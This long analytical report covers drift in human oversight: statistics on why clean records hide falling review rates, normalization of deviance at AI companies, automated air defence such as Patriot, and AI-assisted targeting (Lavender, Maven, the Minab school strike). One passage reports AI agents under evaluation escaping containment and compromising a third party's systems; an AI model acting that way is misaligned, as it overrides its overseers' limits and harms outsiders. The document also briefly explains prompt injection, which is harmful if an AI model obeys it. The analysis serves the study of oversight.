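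Rasmussen concluded that if one immediate cause of such an accident had been absent, another would very likely have set it off later. Nobody can rerun the voyage to test this strong claim, but his advice about prevention depends less on it. He argued that safety campaigns create a counter-pressure that lasts only as long as they do. Widening the safety margin may not help either, because people adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Research on "high-reliability" organisations examines places that seem to resist the pressure towards that boundary for long periods.

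An investigator would look for different things in a team that reviews AI output under each of the three models. In Vaughan's, reviewers notice a strange output, decide after some analysis that it is harmless, and treat that decision as a precedent for accepting a stranger output. In Snook's, the reviewers stop checking figures because they think the compliance department does it, while compliance has stopped because it thinks the reviewers do. In Rasmussen's, the caseload rises a little every quarter and the reviewers keep finding slightly faster methods.

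The remedy depends on which mechanism caused the drift. A team with bad precedents needs to compare new cases with its original standard. If two departments each rely on checks that the other has abandoned, they need to find out what the other really does, and giving them more time might change nothing. Training a team whose caseload keeps growing will probably help only temporarily. The mechanisms can also combine, as they did at NASA, where schedule pressure made it easier to accept each new precedent.

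A low standard alone does not show that an organisation has drifted. If Cigna's claims system always let doctors sign refusals without opening a file, the doctors may never have had a more careful routine to drift from.

### Why drift gives no warning

Suppose a team reviews 100 AI outputs a day and one output in 1,000 is seriously wrong. The team will receive one seriously wrong output every ten days on average. If it catches 90 per cent of these, it will miss one about every 100 days. If only one missed error in ten ever becomes visible, for instance through a complaint or an accident, the team will see a failure about once in 1,000 days.

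If the catch rate falls to 50 per cent, the team misses an error every 20 days and sees a failure about once in 200 days. The risk has risen fivefold, but the team still has about a 61 per cent chance (e^(−100/200)) of seeing no failure in the next 100 days.

| Catch rate | Errors missed in 100 days, on average | Visible failures, on average | Chance of seeing none in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
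| 90% | 1 | One in 1,000 days | 90% |
| 50% | 5 | One in 200 days | 61% |
| 0% | 10 | One in 100 days | 37% |

Even a team that approved everything unread would have a better than one in three chance of a clean record over 100 days, so a manager learns very little from such a record. If the manager had considered catch rates of 90 and 50 per cent equally likely, the clean record should raise the probability of the 90 per cent rate only to about 60 per cent.

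Waiting longer helps, but only slowly. If the team caught 50 per cent of errors, it would need about 600 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. That failure wouldn't prove that the team had become careless, because a team that still caught 90 per cent of errors would have a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one in the same period.

Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, *n* cases in a row without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If each case has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

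In the example, 100 quiet days amount to 10,000 clean outputs, which gives an upper limit of three visible failures in 10,000. Even a team that checked nothing would have only one visible failure in 10,000 outputs, so the record can't rule out that nobody was checking. Ruling out a catch rate of 50 per cent would take about 60,000 clean outputs, or 600 days.

The shuttle fleet had a far shorter record before Challenger's last launch. It had flown 24 times, with O-ring damage on fourteen of those flights, according to the overview *Rasmussen and practical drift*. By the rule of three, 24 successful flights are compatible with a disaster rate as high as about one in eight. The rule also assumes that every case carries the same risk, but the last launch took place in unusual cold. An AI team makes a similar assumption if it counts clean cases from before the latest software update.

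More accurate AI would make drift even harder to notice. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University worried that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves, though he offered no data. If serious errors in the example fell to one in 10,000, a team with a 50 per cent catch rate would see a failure only once in 2,000 days. It would miss an error once every 200 days, half as often as the careful team did with the older system. Harm could therefore fall even as people checked less, but the visible record would be almost useless for telling whether this had happened.

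"No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," Rasmussen wrote. A team that counts only visible failures has a poor measure of its reviewing, because in the short run that count barely changes when reviewers catch fewer errors. The team could instead plant 50 known errors in its queue. If its catch rate had fallen from 90% to 50%, it could expect reviewers to catch 25 of them rather than 45. The drop would show as soon as they had worked through the planted cases, whether the cause was fatigue, workload or a changed standard.

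### The argument about AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI model in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. He argued that companies let unreliable output trigger consequential actions, see that it mostly goes well, and then relax or skip human oversight. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed the essay and quoted its central claim that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

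A clean record is even less informative than the rule of three implies when someone may attack the system. The rule assumes that failures happen by chance with a constant probability, but attackers choose when to strike and may not try until a system controls something valuable. Thousands of days without a serious attack are therefore little evidence of how the system will perform when one comes. The passages that Willison quotes give a plausible reason for drift, but they contain no measurements of how much companies checked before and after a run of successes, so they don't show how often drift has happened.

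Willison summarises Vaughan's idea as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards. The part about ignoring protocols is close to the theory Vaughan rejected. If AI companies drift as NASA did, their paperwork may be in order, and an auditor who looks only for skipped steps would find nothing wrong.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stay closer to Vaughan on this point. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They focus mainly on how companies decide to release AI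 models, although the same pressures could affect the people who review a model's output.

Barkett and colleagues' comparison of AI companies with Boeing is most specific on independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Leading AI companies likewise write, carry out and enforce the safety policies that are meant to limit their own releases. This establishes a conflict of interest, but drift also requires a change over time. AI companies have no mature standard to depart from, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, and whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. Entrenchment may therefore describe the danger better than normalization of deviance, because a company can lock in a low standard without ever having had a higher one.

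The evidence for false assurance has a similar gap. Barkett and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised a third party's production systems. The incident is good evidence that the containment was inadequate, but showing normalization would also require evidence that the company had seen smaller escapes before and come to accept them.

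Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is conceptual. "Consistency is not proof," they write, and they accept that departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies could also come from organisations that are learning. To separate the two explanations, they propose studying successive versions of company policies. Changes should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and moves by competitors if it is normalizing deviance. The test is worth doing, though the timing will often be ambiguous, since a rival's new model can bring both competitive pressure and new information about risk.

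### Hindsight and useful deviation

Investigators who work backwards from an accident will almost always find departures from procedure. One official familiar with the investigations of the Black Hawk shootdown counted more than 130 mistakes. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can get the effect of a strike by working exactly to rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whom *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes, argued that deviations may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents.

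Studying only accidents can mislead investigators about whether drift causes them. Suppose that 80 of 100 teams have drifted from their procedures, and that four of those 80 have an accident, as does one of the 20 teams that kept to the rules. Investigators would find drift in four of the five accidents and might well blame it. Yet the accident rate is 5 per cent in both groups, which they could not discover from the accidents alone.

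Vaughan's work is less vulnerable to this objection than most. She used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to trace how engineers had interpreted the damage at the time, and she warned that signals that looked strong to outsiders had looked mixed or weak to insiders. Her theory also came before a second disaster that seemed to fit it. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia, after earlier flights had survived similar foam losses. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan remarked that his predecessor might have said the same of O-ring erosion before 1986.

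Columbia makes it harder to dismiss the account of Challenger as hindsight. But both cases come from one agency, and researchers studied both because they ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues also chose their cases for their records, and say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. A stronger test would follow many organisations from before any accident and compare those that drifted with those that didn't.

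Another objection is that deviation often makes work succeed. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argued that changes in how people work are normally a "drift to success", as people gradually learn to handle situations that the procedure's writers did not foresee. *Rasmussen and practical drift* replies that broken procedures are only one part of drift, which also includes changes in how people perceive risk and set priorities. The reply is fair, but it makes drift harder to identify, because someone has to judge whether the new perception of risk is worse than the old one or better informed.

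In the Black Hawk case, the F-15 pilots had no schedule of helicopter flights, but the F-16 pilots in the same operation did, because the head of their squadron had gone beyond the usual routine to get one. This made his pilots less likely to mistake a friendly helicopter for an enemy, but it also misled the commander of the whole operation. He flew with the F-16s, saw the schedule at their briefings and assumed that every squadron received it.

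## What did automated air defence do to human control?

The main evidence that practice has lowered the standard of human control over weapons comes from air defence. At least 89 militaries operate systems that detect aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them and fire at those classed as threats. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems and studied incidents in which four systems shot down airliners or friendly jets. They concluded that human control had in some situations become "meaningless" in two senses: operators could not deliberate about a particular shot, and their part in these decisions had shrunk over the decades as designers automated more tasks.

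Bode and Watts also argue that militaries have tacitly accepted this smaller role for operators as appropriate, which would make it a procedural norm. This is harder to establish than the claim that operators have a difficult job, because it requires evidence that the role changed and that militaries accepted the change.

### From controller to supervisor

Engineers automated air defence because they thought people were too slow. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces the change to the 1960s, when militaries feared that existing defences could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. In the French Crotale system, software now handles the decisions involved in detecting and tracking a target. Operators, who once did this work themselves, now mostly watch the software do it and have limited time to override its choice of sensor.

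Bode and Watts identify three obstacles to doing the new job well. One is weak situational awareness, or a poor grasp of what is nearby, what it means and what will probably happen next. Supervisors have too little to do for long periods and then too much at once. Major General Michael Vane of the US Army described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

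Another obstacle is complexity. The American Patriot system used more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle, so its operators could hardly follow how it reached a classification, and engineers could not test it in every situation it might meet. The last obstacle is time. The Russian-made Tor system can reportedly go from identifying a target to launching a missile in eight seconds.

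New technology can also help operators. An infrared camera on the Crotale lets them see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The crews in several of the incidents had no such second source of information to compare with the radar.

### Five aircraft

The incidents that Bode and Watts examined differ in how much the machine did:

| Aircraft | System | What the crew thought it was | Time to decide | Who or what fired |
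|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (290 dead) | Aegis | Iranian F-14 fighter | About 4 minutes | The crew, on the captain's decision |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 (2 dead) | Patriot | Anti-radiation missile | About 1 minute | The crew |
| US Navy F-18, 2003 (1 dead) | Patriot | Ballistic missile | Unclear | The system, in automatic mode |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 (298 dead) | Buk | Probably a Ukrainian military transport | Unclear | Unclear |
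| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 (176 dead) | Tor-M1 | Cruise missile | About 10 seconds | Probably the crew |

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down the Iranian airliner. Its Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending. Aegis had apparently changed the airliner's track number automatically and given the old number to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received data on the Navy plane instead. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis system, and held his fire because the plane "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft".

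Automation was only part of the cause. The year before, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark after the ship's captain decided not to engage it, and the United States had since given its commanders more freedom to shoot first.

The Iranian crew that shot down the Ukrainian airliner had heard several warnings of incoming cruise missiles that night. According to Iran, the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not reach his superiors. The Buk crew in eastern Ukraine were probably working from a single launch vehicle, without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it. Both crews had to identify an aircraft with little information from outside their own vehicle.

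### One minute over Kuwait

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the Tornado incident step by step. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

Patriot's software compared the Tornado's flight with the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Programmers had based the profile on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on the ones Iraq was known to have, so it was very broad, and the Tornado's descent fitted it. A symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

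The crew then checked the track with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no answer, and the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

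The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They shot down the Tornado, killing both men aboard. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

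The IFF query was a weaker check than it seemed, because the software already treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew got no reply, they mostly confirmed evidence the system had already used. The same problem can arise wherever reviewers check a machine's conclusion against the evidence behind it. Calling someone who knew which aircraft were returning would have been a more independent check.

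The inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the broad missile profile, training, missing communications and flight route planning. The crew had followed their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

A report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, helps explain why trusting the system was risky even if it seldom made mistakes. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised all nine missiles but mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 alarms, or nearly a third, would have been false.

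The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the board recommended giving operators more control when many friendly aircraft were in the sky.

### How the Army learned to trust Patriot

The US Army did not always tell crews to rely on Patriot's automation, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how its attitude changed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

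The contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and mistaken identity is more likely. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

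Crews reversed this practice in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, according to official figures, but a congressional report later put the overall figure below 9 per cent. Some anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but no disaster followed.

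After the war, Hawley writes, the Army became complacent, relied on automatic mode, used less experienced crews and cut their training. According to an account that Bode and Watts cite, a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. The British inquiry nevertheless called the crew "fully trained". Both descriptions could be accurate if the Army's standard for a trained crew had fallen.

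The law did little to prevent this. Bode and Watts point out that since 1987 American law has allowed missile defences such as Patriot to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody defined an affirmative decision. In Hawley's experience, developers and users thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet such requirements.

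After the Tornado incident, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a check, so that the system could not fire until someone returned them to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. The director either did not know this would happen or had forgotten. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker apparently picked up the F-18. The extra step was meant to make human control stricter, but it worked only if the person giving the order understood which mode the system was in.

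The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot. This is a clear case of hardening, but it made Patriot less useful against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a crew can obtain permission. Hawley thought the decision effectively took Patriot "out of the fight".

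The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they were proficient. Similar mistakes occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had done much more to tighten the rules about who could fire than to improve operators' ability to judge when firing was right.

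### What real control would require

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control and want international law to include them. Operators need a functional understanding of how the system selects targets and where it is weak. They need to know enough about what is happening around them. They must also be able to scrutinise the system's output, for example by consulting other sources, instead of over-trusting it. Being able to abort an attack is necessary but not sufficient.

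The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but they met none of the three conditions well. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms, they could not see the wider air traffic, and their main check drew on evidence the software had already used. The conditions would help an investigator find such gaps, but are less useful for deciding when the gaps are small enough to accept, because they set no minimum for understanding or time.

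Hawley came to think from experience that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". Yet he still supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators. If he is right on both points, a law that strictly required the three conditions might prohibit militaries from using some defences when they need them most.

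Bode's 2025 paper extends the argument to loitering munitions, expendable drones that hover over an area, find a target and explode on it. At least 15 militaries use them. Manufacturers mostly describe them as having a human in or on the loop, but many of the weapons seem to have a latent ability to attack without human approval.

The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it is to establish what users do with a weapon. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack autonomously in 2020. Its maker, STM, replied that an operator fully controlled the drone's missions, although STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

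A person launching an anti-personnel drone may have much more time to think before launch than an air defence operator, but may not know exactly what the drone will strike, or where. The models that Bode examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres, and civilians can enter the area after launch. Requiring a longer decision before launch would not solve this problem, but a fresh human check just before the strike might.

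Bode sees the spread of these weapons as further acceptance of a reduced standard of control, though not an intentional one. The evidence is weaker than for Patriot because users may choose not to rely on a weapon's latent abilities, as apparently happens with Anduril's Altius drone. Bode's prediction that armies at war will eventually use such abilities is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Can failures show that a norm has changed?

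The 2022 book by Bode and Huelss relies on five failures of air defence systems. Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy challenged this evidence in a review of the book. He argued that human failure was the root cause of every case and that the connection with autonomy is therefore weak. He thought some of the failures even supported the claim that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm people cause. The incidents partly support him, because the F-18 is the only one of the five aircraft that a system clearly shot down without a human decision to fire.

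But identifying a human error does not explain why people made it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the confusion aboard the Vincennes to the design of Aegis in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His managers objected, partly because screen space was limited. Without the indicator, operators had to work out the rate themselves during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. The Pentagon's 153-page investigation referred to the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA.

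Ding's argument is also a problem for Bode and Watts, because if contractors largely determine the operator's role before a crew uses the system, the crew's habits may explain little. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field. Bode can reply that design is also a practice, but this makes her theory harder to distinguish from Ding's.

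Patriot's history is better evidence for the influence of users. The automatic mode existed from the start. The Army first advised against using it, then came to rely on it. Upgrades to counter ballistic missiles encouraged the change, but they did not require the Army to cut training.

Highley also objected that an automatic mode does only what people have prescribed. He wrote that Aegis is not a black box, that operators can leave automatic mode at any time, and that the system can show afterwards why it acted. This is a good reason not to equate Aegis with a machine-learning system whose workings are obscure even to its makers. But Patriot also followed its settings when it shot down the F-18, and the director who gave the order did not foresee the result. Records that explain a launch afterwards help investigators more than they help a crew with a minute to decide. If control lies mainly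 in settings that other people chose earlier, operators have less of it than they did.

His complaint that Bode and Huelss ignored the far more numerous successes is strongest if the question is whether air defence works. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine Patriot engagements with Iraqi missiles in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Those missiles killed no coalition forces. Anyone deciding whether to keep Patriot should weigh those results against the two friendly aircraft it shot down.

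The successes are much weaker evidence of whether the standard of human control fell. An operator can approve a correct shot without understanding it, and the system's reputation from 1991 seems to have encouraged the Army to ask less of its crews. Failures alone are not enough evidence either. They show what went wrong on unusual days, often in a panic, and the same weak supervision may have been just as common years earlier. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, mentions that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. More such cases would not reveal a trend without evidence of how those crews and earlier ones worked.

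The catalogue of 28 systems is not limited to those involved in accidents, but it records technical features, which are poor evidence of daily habits. Hawley's account is more useful evidence because it compares the Army's guidance, training and trust before and after 1991. However, it is one insider's account of one system, and he had warned the Army against its course. His account is less likely to be a product of hindsight, though, because he wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of such automation in 1992, eleven years before the accidents.

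Highley also argued that if human control had been slipping, public and legal debate had many chances to expose it. This is weak evidence, because much of what crews do is secret and Bode's own theory predicts that diplomats will overlook established practice. But he was right to call it hyperbole when Bode and Huelss wrote that the integration of autonomous features into air defence "has not been questioned". The Defense Science Board questioned how Patriot operated, and the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire.

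The reaction to the F-18 incident suggests that the older standard had survived, at least officially. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Hart's test for a standard is whether people are criticised for departing from it. By that test, the Army still expected operators to step in when the machine was wrong, although in training and routine practice it had come to accept much less.

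## What happens to human review when AI proposes targets?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. Officers who plan air strikes are seldom in that position. Most of the buildings on their lists will still be there the next day, so the time they can give each one depends largely on how many targets their commanders want and how many people check them. AI has greatly reduced the work of proposing a target, but it is less clear that it has equally reduced the work of discovering that a proposal is wrong.

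### From detection to signature

Work on an air strike begins when analysts identify a building, vehicle or person as a possible target and record their reasons. In the American system, specialised analysts typically designate buildings years before a strike, with several layers of oversight, according to a former senior defence official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. But it is possible that nobody looks at a target's entry again until someone considers a strike. Planners then select targets from the database, match each with a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander approves the strike, a crew carries it out, and analysts assess the damage.

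Decision support systems now contribute to most of the steps before approval. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models mark possible targets in drone or satellite video with a yellow box. The user selects one, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, has also been used with Maven to identify points of interest, though The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets.

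The person who approves a strike can reject any proposed target, but the software has already influenced which targets that person considers, in what order and with what evidence. A reviewer who examines the evidence carefully may still not notice that a relevant report is missing.

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an early version of Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. A person decided to attack, but would probably not have faced that decision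 without the software. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to find out who was in it.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known account of human review in AI-assisted targeting comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation called *Lavender* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

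According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had been right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target and added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another recalled that they had at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later checked only that the target was a man.

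If these accounts are accurate, the check caught almost none of the errors that mattered most. The officers reasoned that a woman on the list had to be a mistake because Hamas's armed wing had no women. But any male teacher or policeman whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly included.

The sample was large enough to estimate an error rate. With 300 names, for example, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points either way. The sample was less useful for deciding how much to check afterwards. The number of people marked depended on the army's threshold score, which Abraham's sources said changed. An accuracy of 90 per cent at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at a lower one, where the evidence against each person is weaker.

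The 20-second check reflected a decision about staff and urgency as well as the number of names on the list. One officer could have checked all 37,000 names at that speed in about 206 hours. A hundred officers could have given each name ten minutes and finished in about eight working days, though the army was fighting a war and may not have had a hundred qualified people to spare.

Human review eroded in two ways. When the army gave its approval after the sample check, it explicitly decided to accept a known error rate, much as NASA signed off on O-ring damage. The reduction from checking for confusion to checking for a male voice sounds more like a habit that officers developed as they came to trust the system. One officer's remark, "that was enough", suggests that the reduced check had become permissible, because it concerns what counted as adequate as well as what people did. However,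 a single officer's remark does not show what the rest of the army accepted.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It said that what the journalists called Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In both accounts, a computer system organised information about suspected militants and a person was supposed to check it. The accounts differ on what the system produced and how much checking took place.

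Some of the background is on record. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which the Guardian later reported, the head of data science of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas. He stressed that people made the decisions. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving US Air Force officer, also lists Lavender among the systems Israel has used to recommend targets. But the 20 seconds, the 10 per cent and the sweeping approval rest on anonymous testimony. The Guardian published the same officers' accounts at the same time as +972, so its article does not independently confirm them.

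Lawyers have since focused on the duty to verify. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to confirm that a target is not civilian, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the duty to verify also binds states as customary law. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army must have thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activities before attacking them for taking part in hostilities. Human Rights Watch argued in September 2024 that Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them could breach the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and taking precautions.

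None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum error rate. A commander may lawfully start from a fallible list if officers then verify the names on it. The legal difficulty arises if the score replaces verification, because an officer cannot tell from an average accuracy of 90 per cent whether the system is wrong about a particular man. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, but an army that could have assigned more reviewers would find it harder to argue that it could spend only 20 seconds on each name.

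### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through more drone video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. One American command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

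The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested AI-assisted targeting in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison covers the cell's output, not its ability to catch errors. To test whether a small cell would notice that a building listed as a barracks had become a school, organisers would have to plant such errors in the exercise.

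The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a tenfold increase, according to CSIS, over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. Maven supported almost all of the strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters.

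Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot, but that promise does not specify how much they would check. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, feared that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply relied on the machine. She was describing a danger and had no measurements of what officers did.

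### How much time did the pace allow?

The American military has not published how many people checked targets or how long they took. The number of strikes nevertheless limits the average time available, and a simple formula gives that limit for any assumed number of staff:

review time per target = (reviewers × hours each × share of time spent checking) ÷ targets

Suppose each reviewer works 12 hours a day and spends half of that time checking targets and the rest on weapons, routes and damage reports. Suppose also that each target gets one check, by one person, on the day of the strike. There were about 1,000 targets on the first day and an average of about 342 a day over the first 38 days.

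| Reviewers | Time per target on the first day | Time per target at the 38-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, such as a commander who approves every strike personally | 22 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 20, the size of the cell in the exercise | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100 | 36 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 2,000, the size of the 2003 cell | 12 hours | 35 hours |

If two people had to check each target separately, as the EU AI Act requires for remote identification of people, each reviewer would have half as much time per target. But staff had surely prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. If 20 reviewers had spread the first 1,000 targets over five days, they would have had 36 minutes for each instead of seven.

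The first row matters even for a well-staffed headquarters. A large team may examine every target at length, but if one commander must approve them all, that commander can give each strike only seconds on a busy day. The commander's approval then adds little checking, and its value depends on whether the people below had enough time and whether their doubts reached the commander. NASA's top reviewers had a similar problem.

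The pace eased after the first day but remained high. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported 5,500 American targets by 11 March, which works out at about 400 a day after the first 24 hours. In an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, called the time operators have to review a target "exceedingly small". The daily rate supports his claim if a few dozen people did the checking, but not if thousands did. The rate is also only an average, and officers might reasonably pass a known missile battery in a minute and spend hours on a building next to a clinic, provided they can tell in advance which cases are difficult.

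### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though counts differ. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

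The best-supported cause is outdated data. The American targeting database still listed the site as military about ten years after the wall went up. One source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected the change, but the finding never reached the database (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

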